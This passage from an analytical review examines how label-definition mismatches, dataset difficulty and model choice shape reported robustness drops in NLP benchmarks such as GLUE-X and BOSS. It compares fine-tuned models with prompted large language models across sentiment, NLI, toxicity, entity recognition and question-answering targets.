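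Relabelling gives some idea of the size of the effect. By 2018, Kalouli, Real and de Paiva had rechecked 3,016 SICK pairs and changed 409 labels (13.6%), according to Hu and colleagues. They changed 190 from neutral to contradiction and 198 from entailment to neutral. The first group includes a pair in which one sentence describes two girls lying on the ground and the other describes two girls sitting on it. On the rechecked pairs, these changes could move a score by at most 13.6 points, less than half of BERT's drop. However, the pairs were not a random sample, and the three researchers were correcting mistakes. Relabelling SICK by SNLI's rules might change more labels.

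Hu and colleagues then checked the 409 changes themselves and agreed with only 246. They also tested MonaLog, a program that draws inferences using fixed rules of logic, which scored 77.2% against SICK's original labels and 81.7% against their corrected labels. The sentences and the program were the same in both tests, so the labels alone accounted for the 4.5-point difference, though the team had developed MonaLog with the corrected labels in mind. BERT, which learns from the labels, scored 86.7% with the original labels and 85.0% with the corrected ones.

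Kalouli and colleagues later relabelled all of SICK and concluded that no guidelines, however specific, would remove the disagreement. They trace much of it to a conflict between logic and common sense. If a woman is cutting a tomato, most people would accept that she is slicing it, but a logician would object that she may be cutting it into squares.

SICK has a large effect on GLUE-X, where it is one of MNLI's three targets, along with MNLI's mismatched section and SNLI. T5-large scores 88.83 on MNLI and averages 76.36 on the targets. It should score about 89 on the mismatched section, which closely resembles the source, and a T5-large scored 87.32 on SNLI in the BOSS experiments. If the three targets count equally, its score on SICK must be about 53, close to BERT's 55. SICK, the one target whose labels are in doubt, would then account for nearly all of the 12.5 points that T5-large loses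 on this task.

A large drop can also occur when two datasets define their labels in the same way. *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2023) says it is safe to assume that SNLI and MNLI do, because their annotators had very similar instructions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis make the same assumption, yet their BERT model lost 14.9 points going from SNLI to MNLI, and an LSTM lost 30.4.

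### Paraphrases and duplicate questions

MRPC contains pairs of sentences from news stories. Its raters could label two sentences equivalent even if one had a minor detail the other lacked. In QQP, a positive label means that two questions are duplicates, so the same answer would work for both.

A model trained on MRPC may treat the month as a minor detail and call "How can I learn to swim?" and "How can I learn to swim in a month?" paraphrases. QQP's annotators might well say that the questions need different answers, which would make the model wrong. Conversely, a model trained on QQP may reject a pair of news sentences because of a detail that MRPC's raters ignored.

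GLUE-X trains models on each of the two datasets and tests them on the other. ELECTRA-large lost an average of 22.6 points when trained on MRPC and 12.6 when trained on QQP, but these averages also include tests on pairs of tweets, so they don't isolate the loss from switching between news sentences and questions.

If the two rules conflicted badly, the models that learned MRPC's rule best might do worst on its targets. But across the 19 fine-tuned models in Yang and colleagues' tables, the correlation between the MRPC score and the average target score is about +0.6, although they describe the scores as inversely correlated. The models that did better on MRPC carried over more to the targets than they lost to any conflict between the labels.

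### Neutral sentiment

The neutral Amazon reviews in BOSS are the three-star ones, whose writers often like some things about a product and dislike others. DynaSent's annotators judged single sentences and had separate labels for "mixed" and "no sentiment", and only sentences with no sentiment count as neutral. "The case arrived on Tuesday" would be neutral in DynaSent, but a model trained on the Amazon reviews has learned from few neutral examples like it and may label it positive or negative.

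Yuan and colleagues balanced the labels, so about a third of DynaSent's test items are neutral. Errors on those items can account for at most 33 of the 43.6 points that T5-large lost. At least 10 points must therefore come from sentences that DynaSent's annotators labeled positive or negative.

The labels may differ there too. The Amazon training data leaves out two-star and four-star reviews, so "positive" means five stars and "negative" means one. The team also removed mild opinions from Yelp and SST, but described no such step for SemEval or DynaSent, which still contain mild praise and complaints. An Amazon-trained model could easily classify "not a bad album" as a three-star opinion, while an annotator would call it positive.

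T5-large's two largest drops in sentiment analysis were on SemEval and DynaSent, the datasets that kept their mild opinions. The drops may have other causes, since SemEval consists of tweets and DynaSent includes sentences written to fool a model. Scoring the model again without the mild items in both datasets would help separate these causes.

### Toxic comments and hateful tweets

Civil Comments gives each comment a toxicity score from 0 to 1, based on the share of raters who found it toxic. Yuan and colleagues count a comment as toxic if the score is at least 0.5. In Implicit Hate, annotators sorted tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and no hate, and BOSS counts both kinds of hate as toxic.

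A model that correctly applies Civil Comments' definition of toxicity can be marked wrong on Implicit Hate, which labels hate instead. A crude insult to a stranger is toxic in Civil Comments, but it may not count as hate because it isn't aimed at a group. A politely worded stereotype may count as hate, even though fewer than half of the Civil Comments raters would have found it toxic.

The table shows how the T5-large trained on Civil Comments, which scored 87.15 there, did on datasets with different definitions.

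| Target | What counts as toxic | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | Offensive language | Tweets | 85.00 |
| Hate Speech | Hate speech | Forum posts | 80.43 |
| HSOL | Hate speech or offensive language | Tweets | 75.98 |
| AbuseAnalyzer | Hateful content | Social media posts | 74.41 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic statements about minority groups | Written by GPT-3 | 68.83 |
| Implicit Hate | Explicit or implicit hate | Tweets | 63.77 |

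OLID and Implicit Hate both consist of tweets, but the model's scores on them are 21 points apart. "Offensive" is close to what the model learned to detect, and "implicit hate" is much further from it. But differences in definition can't explain the whole pattern, because HSOL also counts offensive language and the model lost 11 points on it. Implicit hate is also harder to recognise, regardless of how it is labelled.

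Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, use the term "task formulation bias" for differences in what datasets count as abuse. They point out that most definitions cover explicit abuse, while definitions of implicit abuse vary substantially. They trained a classifier on Wikipedia discussions, where "toxic" means likely to make someone leave the conversation, and tested it on several categories of tweet. The classifier transferred best to tweets labelled "abusive", which means strongly rude or hurtful, and worst to tweets labelled "sexist".

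They also found that part of the drop in performance came from the topics in the training data. More than half of the training comments were about Wikipedia itself, such as editing and deleting articles. When they removed these comments, the classifier did better on both abusive and normal tweets, and its results on Wikipedia did not change. The label definitions were the same before and after, so they can't explain the improvement.

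Checking definitions is not always easy. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) lists datasets that researchers had used in cross-dataset tests, and their positive labels include "hateful", "offensive", "toxic" and even "mildly toxic". For *Define Your Terms* (2024), researchers gathered the label definitions of existing datasets on offensive speech and had to ask the creators for any missing from the original papers.

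### Names in legal text and the length of an answer

In entity recognition, even the list of labels can differ. Few-NERD, the source in BOSS, has eight types: person, organization, location, building, art, product, event and miscellaneous. CoNLL has only the first three and miscellaneous. "World Cup" is an event in Few-NERD but miscellaneous in CoNLL, so a model that finds the name and labels it an event gets no credit unless someone converts the label. If a model finds all 100 names in a text and labels 80 correctly, but gives the other 20 a type the target dataset doesn't use, its F1 score is 80 instead of 100.

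Yuan and colleagues describe two ways of handling Few-NERD's extra entity types. When choosing datasets, they merged these types into miscellaneous. In the main experiments, they kept all eight of Few-NERD's types and considered no conversion necessary for CoNLL. But the scores they report for the two stages are identical to two decimal places, including 69.10 on CoNLL and 48.01 on E-NER, so it is unclear which scheme produced them.

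E-NER consists of legal text, and the version in BOSS labels all legal entities as miscellaneous. A model trained on Few-NERD would probably label a court as an organization. If E-NER counts the court as a legal entity, that answer is scored as wrong, even though the model found the name and gave it a sensible type. The model's low score on E-NER may also reflect unfamiliar vocabulary and long sentences, and an F1 score doesn't distinguish a missed name from a name with the wrong type.

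Question answering has no labels in this sense, but annotators still follow conventions about how much text to mark. The usual F1 score depends on those conventions. If $p$ is the share of the model's words that are in the reference and $r$ is the share of the reference's words that the model gave, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

Suppose the reference is "Obama" and the model answers "President Barack Obama". Then $p$ is 1/3, $r$ is 1 and the score is 0.5, although any reader would accept the answer. If one team's annotators usually marked full names and titles and another team's marked only surnames, a model trained on the first team's data would lose points on the second team's data even if it understood every passage.

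### When a mismatch flatters the model

Neutral reviews, which IMDb and DSC lack, are usually the hardest to classify. Suppose that a model correctly classifies 95% of positive reviews, 95% of negative reviews and 75% of neutral ones. It scores 88.3% on a test with equal numbers of each and 95% on a test without neutral reviews. A researcher who used the first test as the source and the second as the target would report a gain of 6.7 points, even though the model was no better on any kind of review.

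T5-large scores 90.94 on the source and 95.63 on DSC, although both consist of Amazon product reviews. This gain of 4.69 points gives a rough idea of the effect of having no neutral reviews. That absence may not explain the whole gain, since DSC's reviews are also more than twice as long on average. But if it does, IMDb should be compared with DSC instead of the source, and the apparent gain of 1.75 points from products to films becomes a loss of 2.94.

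So part of the evidence that models' performance drops little on review datasets comes from the missing neutral class. The rest holds up, because the drop was also small on Yelp, which has all three labels, though that may be partly because Yelp's labels are derived from star ratings by the same rule as Amazon's. This mismatch in labels doesn't affect the older pairing of SST-2 with IMDb, since neither dataset has a neutral class.

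Something similar may have happened in NLI. T5-large scored 77.63 on BioNLI and 75.67 on DocNLI, and Yuan and colleagues left both datasets out of BOSS because the model's performance dropped little on them. Both have two labels, whereas the model had learned three from MNLI. If "neutral" and "contradiction" both counted as "not entailed", as in HANS, confusing the two would not have lowered the model's score. The SNLI-trained BERT lost points on SICK for that confusion.

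Merging labels is still common. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combines sixteen hate-speech datasets and counts both hateful and offensive posts as hate where a dataset distinguished them. The paper warns that this may inflate apparent recall, the share of hateful posts that a model finds, on datasets that originally had a broader positive class. Plain insults then count as hate, and they are usually easier to detect than veiled hostility.

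### Prompting with examples from the target

In one experiment that bears directly on the question, Yuan and colleagues gave three large language models from 2022 and 2023 a few worked examples in the prompt, first from the source dataset and then from the target's own training data. If a model fails because it doesn't know the target's labelling rules, examples from the target should help. The table shows how many points each score changed after the switch to target examples. It leaves out the entity recognition results for LLaMA-7B, which scored below 1 on that task with either kind of example.

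| Target | GPT-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | +1.92 | +0.86 | −2.93 |
| SemEval | +1.53 | −3.74 | +4.59 |
| SST | −0.12 | −3.28 | −5.34 |
| ToxiGen | −2.17 | −1.71 | +1.06 |
| ANLI | +0.25 | −0.97 | −0.03 |
| WANLI | −0.01 | −0.26 | −0.19 |
| CoNLL | −0.90 | −1.25 | – |
| WNUT | +1.13 | −1.39 | – |
| AdversarialQA | +3.51 | +0.32 | −0.26 |
| NewsQA | +6.26 | +1.36 | +4.17 |

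NewsQA is the only target on which all three models improved. GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 50.37 to 56.63 on NewsQA but barely moved on ANLI, from 49.47 to 49.72. Yuan and colleagues suggest that question-answering datasets differ in text length or question style, and that the target's examples made the task clearer. A few examples are enough to show how long an answer should be. ANLI uses the same three labels as MNLI, so the models probably learned little about the labels from its examples, and the low score on ANLI more likely reflects difficult items.

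On this reading, unfamiliar conventions lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's NewsQA score by about 6 points. With source examples, the model scored 82.82 on SQuAD and 50.37 on NewsQA, so those 6 points are about a fifth of the gap.

However, the experiment can't settle whether the labels mean the same thing. NewsQA examples also show a model what CNN articles and questions about them look like, so some of the gain may come from the text rather than the answer convention. A small gain elsewhere doesn't rule out a mismatch, because a few examples can hardly teach a model where annotators drew the line between a neutral sentence and a mildly positive one. These models had also never trained on the source labels, so they had less to unlearn than the fine-tuned T5-large.

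The comparison also leaves out Implicit Hate and E-NER, two of the most doubtful cases. BOSS uses them only as test data, so there were no training examples to put in the prompt.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues estimate how much of the drops they report is due to differences in labels. A small sample would be enough to do so. Annotators who had learned the source dataset's labeling rules could relabel 500 items from each target dataset, and if 15% of the labels changed, the margin of error would be about 3 points either side. The rechecking of SICK comes closest to this, but it measured how often SICK's labels were mistaken, not how often they depart from the rules of SNLI or MNLI. So even for SICK, it is unknown how many of the roughly 30 points BERT lost were due to labels.

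## How conclusions changed after GLUE-X and BOSS

Researchers had reported large drops in performance on unfamiliar text well before GLUE-X and BOSS existed. Some of the clearest reports came in 2019 from studies of reading comprehension, the task of answering questions about a passage. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues called pretrained Transformers "moderately robust", so there was no single earlier view for the two suites to overturn.

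### Question answering in 2019

In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) trained models on six large question-answering datasets, using 75,000 examples from each, and tested each model on the other datasets and on five smaller ones. They also trained a model on each target dataset. On average, even the best model trained on a different dataset scored 31.5% lower than the model trained on the target. This relative target drop compares models on the same dataset, so harder targets can't explain it.

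Their published scores are enough to calculate both kinds of drop for many pairs. The table shows both drops for BERT-Base. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer.

| Source → target | Score on source | Score on target | Target-trained model | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → NewsQA | 78.0 | 31.8 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 14.2 |
| NewsQA → SQuAD | 46.0 | 60.4 | 78.0 | −14.4 | 17.6 |
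| SQuAD → SearchQA | 78.0 | 8.4 | 52.2 | 69.6 | 43.8 |
| HotpotQA → WikiHop | 24.2 | 10.2 | 52.9 | 14.0 | 42.7 |

Here the source drop overstates the loss from changing datasets in some cases and understates it in others. About 70% of the fall from SQuAD to NewsQA comes from NewsQA being harder. A model trained on NewsQA scores 14.4 points higher on SQuAD than on NewsQA, but still 17.6 points below a model trained on SQuAD. Although HotpotQA and WikiHop both require a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, the target drop between them is nearly 43 points, compared with a source drop of 14. Talmor and Berant blame the wording of WikiHop's questions, which come from a database rather than from people.

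BOSS includes both shifts from SQuAD. These older results suggest that most of T5-large's 29-point drop on NewsQA comes from harder questions, while most of its 56-point drop on SearchQA comes from a failure to transfer what it learned on SQuAD. The comparison is rough because BERT-Base is a weaker model and the BOSS scores include partial credit.

In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019), Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues at DeepMind similarly concluded that models were "overfitting to the quirks of particular datasets", and gave SQuAD as their example.

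*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which ten teams trained systems on six question-answering datasets and tested them on twelve others. D-Net, the winning system, scored 84.1 on held-out questions from the six training datasets and 72.5 on the other twelve. The organizers' BERT-Large dropped from 76.3 to 61.8. Both lost about 12 to 15 points even after training on six varied datasets instead of one.

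The teams had sample questions from six of the targets and knew nothing about the other six. D-Net still scored higher on the hidden six (76.1 against 68.9), presumably because they were easier.

In 2020, someone who followed research on question answering would therefore have expected models to be fragile, while someone who followed research on sentiment would have expected them to be robust.

### Whether a source score predicts a target score

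Fisch and colleagues reported a "very strong correlation" between scores on the training datasets and scores on the targets. The correlation was 0.99 for the eleven systems in their main results. Miller and colleagues found a nearly as regular relationship between scores on the old and new SQuAD questions.

Yang and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between source and target scores on most GLUE-X tasks. Across their 19 fine-tuned models, the average source and target scores have a correlation of 0.96. They describe the exceptions inconsistently, calling the relation inverse on MRPC in the main text but extremely weak on both MRPC and QQP in an appendix. Their tables support neither description, since the correlation is about +0.7 on QQP and just as clearly positive on MRPC.

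They suggest that an inverse relation is possible when the test sample is small. But MRPC's targets include more than 400,000 question pairs from QQP, so any shortage of examples must be in the source data.

Source scores are also little help in choosing between models when those scores are close together, as they are on QQP. The models all scored between 88.6 and 90.6 on QQP, but their scores on its targets ranged from 64.8 to 77.2. XLNet-large and T5-base both scored 90.06 on QQP, but 65.25 and 73.20 respectively on the targets.

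A straight line can also mean that the gap grows or that it shrinks. If the target score is $ST = \alpha + \beta\,SS$, then

$$SS - ST = (1-\beta)\,SS - \alpha$$

so the gap widens as models improve if $\beta$ is below 1 and narrows if $\beta$ is above 1. In the 2019 competition $\beta$ was about 1.3, and across the GLUE-X averages it is about 1.2. ELECTRA-large, the best model in GLUE-X, lost 14.6 points, while GPT-2, the weakest, lost 18.1.

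### The shapes in BOSS

Yuan and colleagues drew a similar graph for each of their 15 targets, but they plotted a different set of models. They varied model size, the number of training examples, the length of training and the number of trainable parameters. Many of their points are therefore half-trained models that nobody would deploy, whereas Yang and colleagues compared fully trained ones.

Out-of-distribution scores most often rose in a straight line with source scores, as they did in sentiment, entity recognition and two of the three toxicity targets. Yuan and colleagues take this pattern to mean that the gap between the two scores widens as the source score improves. The sentiment results fit the pattern only loosely. Each sentiment graph has two lines, a shallow one mostly for T5-small and a steeper one for the larger models, which begins at a source score of about 85.

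In question answering, the target score rises slowly at first and then much faster once the model does well on SQuAD, with the sharpest bend on SearchQA. The proposed cause is that models first learn shortcuts that work only on SQuAD and acquire more general skills later. Some of the bend may also come from the SQuAD scale. A five-point gain removes a quarter of a model's errors at 80 but half of them at 90, so equal gains near the top of the scale represent unequal amounts of learning.

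The NLI graphs are V-shaped, with the target score first falling and then recovering as the MNLI score rises. Yuan and colleagues explain this with an idea from work on larger models, that a dataset contains an easy "distractor task" alongside the real one. In MNLI, the distractor would be spotting words that the premise and hypothesis share. A middling model gets good at this and does worse on targets where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer, while a stronger model learns to ignore the distractor. This fits what McCoy and colleagues found with HANS.

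The evidence for the V-shaped pattern is weaker than it looks in the graphs. On ANLI, the plotted range runs only from about 28 to 38, and guessing would score about 33. On ContractNLI, T5-3B and the related model T0-3B both scored exactly 46.29 before any training on MNLI, probably because each gave the same answer to every item. After a handful of training examples, T5-3B scored 11.24. A partly trained model could therefore move up or down by 35 points by changing its default answer. Yuan and colleagues also removed outliers by hand before fitting their lines.

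Yuan and colleagues found that models that did better on Civil Comments did worse on AdvCivil, their set of altered comments. They suggest that the better models rely more on spurious cues, which the alterations remove.

The mix of labels offers a simpler explanation. T0-3B, with no training on the task, scored 10.60 on Civil Comments and 80.92 on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, with source examples in its prompt, scored 89.70 and 20.17. These near mirror images make sense if T0-3B called almost everything toxic, LLaMA-7B called almost nothing toxic, and the datasets have opposite proportions of toxic comments. Suppose that 10% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil are toxic, and that a model calls a share $q$ of comments toxic without regard to what they say. Its expected scores are

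$$SS = 0.9 - 0.8q, \qquad ST = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

As $q$ falls from 1 to 0, the source score rises from 10% to 90% and the target score falls from 80% to 20%, which are almost exactly the ranges the graph covers. Yuan and colleagues say they balanced the labels for toxicity, but it is hard to see how T0-3B could score 10.60 on a balanced test. Their explanation may still be right for well-trained models, but the falling line as a whole is poor evidence that learning the task makes a model less robust.

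The earlier belief mostly holds for finished models. A model with a better source score usually has a better target score too, though the source score doesn't determine how much better.

### Size, pretraining and special training

Talmor and Berant found that a BERT model did 21.2% better on average than DocQA, an older model without BERT's pretraining, on unfamiliar datasets. In the 2019 competition, the top three systems all used XLNet, which came after BERT. Fisch and colleagues gave their BERT-Large baseline extra training on a small amount of data from each of six targets. D-Net, which had no such training, still beat it on five of them, so a better pretrained model helped more than a little target data.

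Yang and colleagues add that model size matters less than the type of model. The table shows the average relative drop in GLUE-X.

| Family | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 18.57% | 18.47% | 16.98% |
| ELECTRA | 20.17% | 21.11% | 16.33% |
| RoBERTa | – | 19.40% | 18.46% |
| XLNet | – | 21.50% | 19.67% |
| BERT | – | 21.91% | 20.97% |

T5-large has twelve times as many parameters as T5-small, but both models lost 14.9 points, and the larger model's relative drop is only 1.6 percentage points smaller. T5-large scores about 7.4 points higher on both the source and the targets. Whether that makes it more robust depends on whether robustness means a smaller loss or a better score on new text.

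Yang and colleagues attribute the differences between model families to architecture, and suggest that new architectures and training methods could improve robustness. But BERT and RoBERTa differ mainly in their training, and RoBERTa-base scored 68.73 on the targets against 65.80 for BERT-large, which has almost three times as many parameters. This suggests that the differences come from pretraining rather than architecture, though the finding covers only models with fewer than 800 million parameters.

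In BOSS, the gains from a larger model varied by dataset. T5-3B scored 1.2 points higher than the smaller T5 on MNLI, but 9.8 points higher on ANLI and 7.5 higher on ContractNLI. On SearchQA it scored 2.7 points lower. Yuan and colleagues call the smaller model T5-large in some tables but T5-base in part of the text, so the difference in size is uncertain.

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 19 fine-tuned models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. It tested them with CheckList, a set of simple tests that each check one ability, such as handling negation. All the models trained on QQP scored above 89% on QQP, but some scored as low as 51% on CheckList. Larger models generally did better, though the improvement levelled off well short of a perfect score, and on some tests accuracy dropped by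 10% from one size to the next.

The evidence that special training methods improve robustness was also thin, both before and after the suites. In the 2019 competition, one team trained its model to hide which dataset a question came from. This added 1.9 points to BERT-Base but only 0.4 to BERT-Large. Yang and colleagues got a slight improvement on MNLI by training only the final layer of RoBERTa-base before the rest. Yuan and colleagues compared five methods with plain fine-tuning, which proved hard to beat. The best method, FreeLB, adds small disturbances to the word vectors during training. It raised the AdvCivil score by 6.1 points but lowered the CoNLL score by 2.4. The worst, an ensemble meant to discourage shortcuts, helped only on SemEval and cut the Amazon score from 90.94 to 50.72.

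### Which tasks are fragile

The clearest reversal was on sentiment analysis, and it came only with BOSS. Hendrycks and colleagues had found small losses on reviews, and GLUE-X confirmed them. In BOSS, T5-large lost between 16 and 44 points. The losses grew because BOSS replaced full-length reviews with single sentences, tweets and adversarially collected text, and added a neutral label. Differences between models can't explain the change, since both suites tested T5-large.

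In question answering and NLI, BOSS mostly confirmed what specialists already knew. Talmor and Berant had found large drops in performance when NewsQA and SearchQA were the target datasets, and HANS and ANLI had already given NLI models a reputation for poor robustness. GLUE-X added grammatical acceptability to the known weaknesses, though people also found the target dataset for that task hard.

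Newer models have changed some conclusions even though the tests stayed the same. Gupta and colleagues collected the training (source) and test (target) sets from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022 and kept the more popular training sets, which left 101 pairs. On 14 of these, at least one of their 19 models scored above 90% on the source and lost no more than 3% on the target. A small model was enough in most of the 14 cases. They argue that these 14 pairs are no longer useful for studying robustness.

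This is a sensible rule for retiring a test, but Gupta and colleagues did not train models on the targets, so some of the 14 may simply be easy.

Almost all the source-target pairs for paraphrase and for checking claims against evidence still exposed failures. Reading comprehension did too, as no model both scored above 90 on the source and kept a similar score on the target. The table gives the best score on several challenge sets among models that scored at least 85 on their source.

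| Challenge set | Task | Best score | Loss from that model's source score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb contrast set, edited reviews | Sentiment | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| SQuAD with distracting sentences (AddSent) | Question answering | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | NLI | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| HANS, subsequence | NLI | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| HANS, constituent | NLI | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| ANLI, third round | NLI | 49.6 | 42.5 |
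| PAWS-QQP | Paraphrase | 50.9 | 42.2 |

Jia and Liang's distracting sentences still lowered scores by 20 points in 2019, but by less than 10 in Gupta and colleagues' tests, which supports Bowman's complaint about outdated citations. HANS is only partly solved, since the best model is nearly perfect on lexical overlap but gets only about 70% on the other two parts. Gupta and colleagues also report 98.9 for HANS as a whole, which can't be right because the three parts are the same size and the best scores on them average 80.1.

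Better training data helped as well. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on WANLI instead of MNLI, lost little or nothing on any part of HANS. But it scored only 78.3 on WANLI itself, which left less room for a drop.

### Gaps change more than rankings

How much performance drops out of distribution depends heavily on which test datasets researchers choose. T5-large trained on MNLI loses about 12 points in GLUE-X and between 26 and 53 in BOSS.

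Rankings are steadier. When the 19 models in GLUE-X are ranked by average score, the rank correlation between source and targets is 0.95. T5-small moves the most, from 17th on the source to 12th on the targets, and no other model moves more than three places. In the 2019 competition, the eleven systems ranked in the same order on the source and the targets except for three swaps between neighbours. A company that picked ELECTRA-large for its GLUE score would also have picked the best model on GLUE-X, but would have overestimated how well it performed there.

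Ranking models by their relative drop in performance gives a different order from ranking them by their out-of-distribution scores. In GLUE-X, T5-small has the fifth-smallest relative drop and ELECTRA-base the fifteenth, but ELECTRA-base scores higher out of distribution, at 67.78 compared with 65.43 for T5-small.

The stability holds for averages over many datasets and for models that clearly differ in quality. It does not hold when models have almost the same source score, as on QQP, or when a test isolates one weakness, as HANS did for the hundred copies of BERT.

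The table sets out how each claim fared and what accounts for any change.

| Claim | Before the suites | GLUE-X | BOSS | What accounts for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better source score means a better target score | Yes, in question answering | Yes, on most tasks | Usually, but V-shaped in NLI and reversed on AdvCivil | Neither new tests nor better models alone: BOSS includes half-trained models, and AdvCivil may have a different mix of labels |
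| Better pretrained models do better on new text | Yes | Yes, and the family matters more than size | Yes, on most targets | Little change |
| Sentiment models are robust | Yes, on reviews | Yes, on reviews | No, on tweets, single sentences and adversarial text | New test sets |
| Question-answering and NLI models are fragile | Yes on NewsQA, SearchQA, HANS and ANLI; no on SNLI | Yes, with losses of 12 to 13 points for T5-large | Yes, with losses of 26 to 56 points | Little change in the verdict; the choice of targets changes the size |
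| Distracting sentences mislead question-answering models | Yes, with a loss of 42 points in 2017 and 20 by 2019 | Not tested | Not tested | New models: Gupta and colleagues found a loss of under 10 points |
| Special training methods improve robustness | Small gains | Slight gain on MNLI | No method helps consistently | Comparison of several methods on the same tests |

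## What large language models add to the dispute

A model trained on the target dataset learns that dataset's labelling habits, which makes it an imperfect basis for comparison. A prompted large language model provides a different one. The researchers instruct it, for example, to decide whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral, and do not fine-tune it on the source or the target. If it still gives the expected labels, it must be possible to infer them from the sentences and the ordinary meaning of the label names.

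Suppose the fine-tuned model scores $f$ on a target and the prompted model scores $p$ on the same items. Then the prompted model is right and the fine-tuned model is wrong on at least a share $p - f$ of the items. Neither hopelessly difficult text nor arbitrary labels can explain the fine-tuned model's mistakes on those items.

### Prompted models on BOSS

Yuan and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo. The table gives both models' scores with no worked examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned model is DeBERTa for entity recognition (CoNLL, E-NER and WNUT) and T5 for the other tasks. The last two columns show how far each score is below the same model's score on the source dataset. Yuan and colleagues print two different sets of toxicity scores for the fine-tuned model, so the table omits that task.

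| Target | Fine-tuned | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5-turbo | Drop, fine-tuned | Drop, GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 47.38 | 70.09 | 74.46 | 43.56 | 11.17 |
| SemEval | 49.90 | 66.86 | 68.33 | 41.04 | 17.30 |
| SST | 75.16 | 77.13 | 77.04 | 15.78 | 8.59 |
| ANLI | 36.19 | 48.44 | 46.84 | 53.21 | 21.94 |
| ContractNLI | 37.06 | 37.40 | 50.82 | 52.34 | 17.96 |
| WANLI | 63.32 | 52.24 | 48.95 | 26.08 | 19.83 |
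| CoNLL | 69.10 | 47.03 | 51.36 | 10.79 | −14.83 |
| E-NER | 48.01 | 35.52 | 30.29 | 31.88 | 6.24 |
| WNUT | 45.45 | 32.54 | 33.35 | 34.44 | 3.18 |
| AdversarialQA | 51.19 | 55.50 | 50.49 | 41.95 | 30.72 |
| NewsQA | 63.77 | 54.78 | 47.68 | 29.37 | 33.53 |
| SearchQA | 37.47 | 63.74 | 64.38 | 55.67 | 16.83 |

The fine-tuned models scored higher on all five source datasets, but the prompted models did better on many of the target datasets. Yuan and colleagues concluded that a fine-tuned model is the better choice for familiar text when there is enough training data, and that a large model with a few examples in its prompt is better for unfamiliar text.

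On DynaSent, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 27 points higher than the fine-tuned model, so on at least 27% of the sentences it was right and the fine-tuned model was wrong. Unless GPT-3.5-turbo had already seen the answers, much of the failure on DynaSent seems to come from the fine-tuned model rather than the dataset.

The comparison shows that DynaSent's labels make sense, but it doesn't rule out that they differ from Amazon's. Adding Amazon examples to the prompt raised scores on DynaSent, to 77.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 74.88 for text-davinci-003, but a handful of examples teaches a model much less than 30,000 would.

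Size alone is unlikely to explain the prompted models' lead over T5-large, although they were also much larger. T5-3B reached only 51.11 on DynaSent after training on the Amazon reviews. LLaMA-7B, about twice as large, scored 54.05 without that training, even though it scored 15 points lower than T5-3B on the Amazon reviews.

A low score from a prompted model is much less informative than a high one. GPT-3.5-turbo scored only 48.95 on WANLI, but it also scored only 68.78 on MNLI, where the fine-tuned model scored 89.40. It had probably not learned how MNLI's annotators distinguished "neutral" from "contradiction", and WANLI is derived from MNLI. In entity recognition, it scored 36.53 even on the source, Few-NERD, which has its own entity types and rules about where a name begins and ends. The fine-tuned models had learned these conventions, which still helped somewhat on the targets.

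The last two columns give another estimate of how much harder each target is. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 33.5 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD, a slightly larger drop than the fine-tuned model's. On SearchQA it scored only 16.8 points lower than on SQuAD, while the fine-tuned model dropped 55.7. This fits the pattern from Talmor and Berant's target-trained models, where the drop on NewsQA came mostly from the dataset being harder and the drop on SearchQA mostly from a failure to transfer.

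### A lopsided source test

One result casts doubt on the size of the sentiment drops. Before any fine-tuning, T5-3B scored 84.55 on Amazon but 33.63 on DynaSent and 34.27 on SemEval, about what random guessing among three labels would give. Its scores stayed exactly the same when Yuan and colleagues added examples to the prompt. The model probably labeled every text positive, which would mean that about 85% of the Amazon test reviews are positive, compared with a third of the DynaSent sentences.

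The fine-tuned model's 90.94 on Amazon would then be only about six points better than answering "positive" every time. If the model labels 95% of the positive reviews correctly, it needs to get only 69% of the others right to score 90.94. On a test with equal numbers of each label, it would then score about 77, so the different mix of labels alone would account for about 13 of the 43.56 points lost on DynaSent. If the model instead labels 92% of the positive reviews correctly, the mix would account for between 3 and 4 points.

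GPT-3.5-turbo's smaller drop may include the same effect, but its 27-point lead on DynaSent does not, because both models were scored on the same target. Comparing two models on one target is therefore more reliable than measuring either model's drop from the source.

### A different result on GLUE-X

Yang and colleagues tested the same two OpenAI models on GLUE-X, with one source example per label in the prompt and 1,000 items per task. Fine-tuned ELECTRA-large beat both models on the targets for seven of the eight tasks. On the MNLI targets, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 66.01 and ELECTRA-large scored 76.94. On the QQP targets, they scored 67.96 and 77.24. GPT-3.5-turbo led only on sentiment, by about a point.

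Their table makes the prompted models look far more robust than ELECTRA-large, but it compares a drop of about 11.5 points with a relative drop of 21.87%. The relative drop is also calculated from an average of 69.68 for ELECTRA-large, although the eight scores beside it average 74.68. In the main results, ELECTRA-large lost 14.56 points, or 16.3%, and GPT-3.5-turbo lost 11.49 points, or 14.7%, so the two were quite close.

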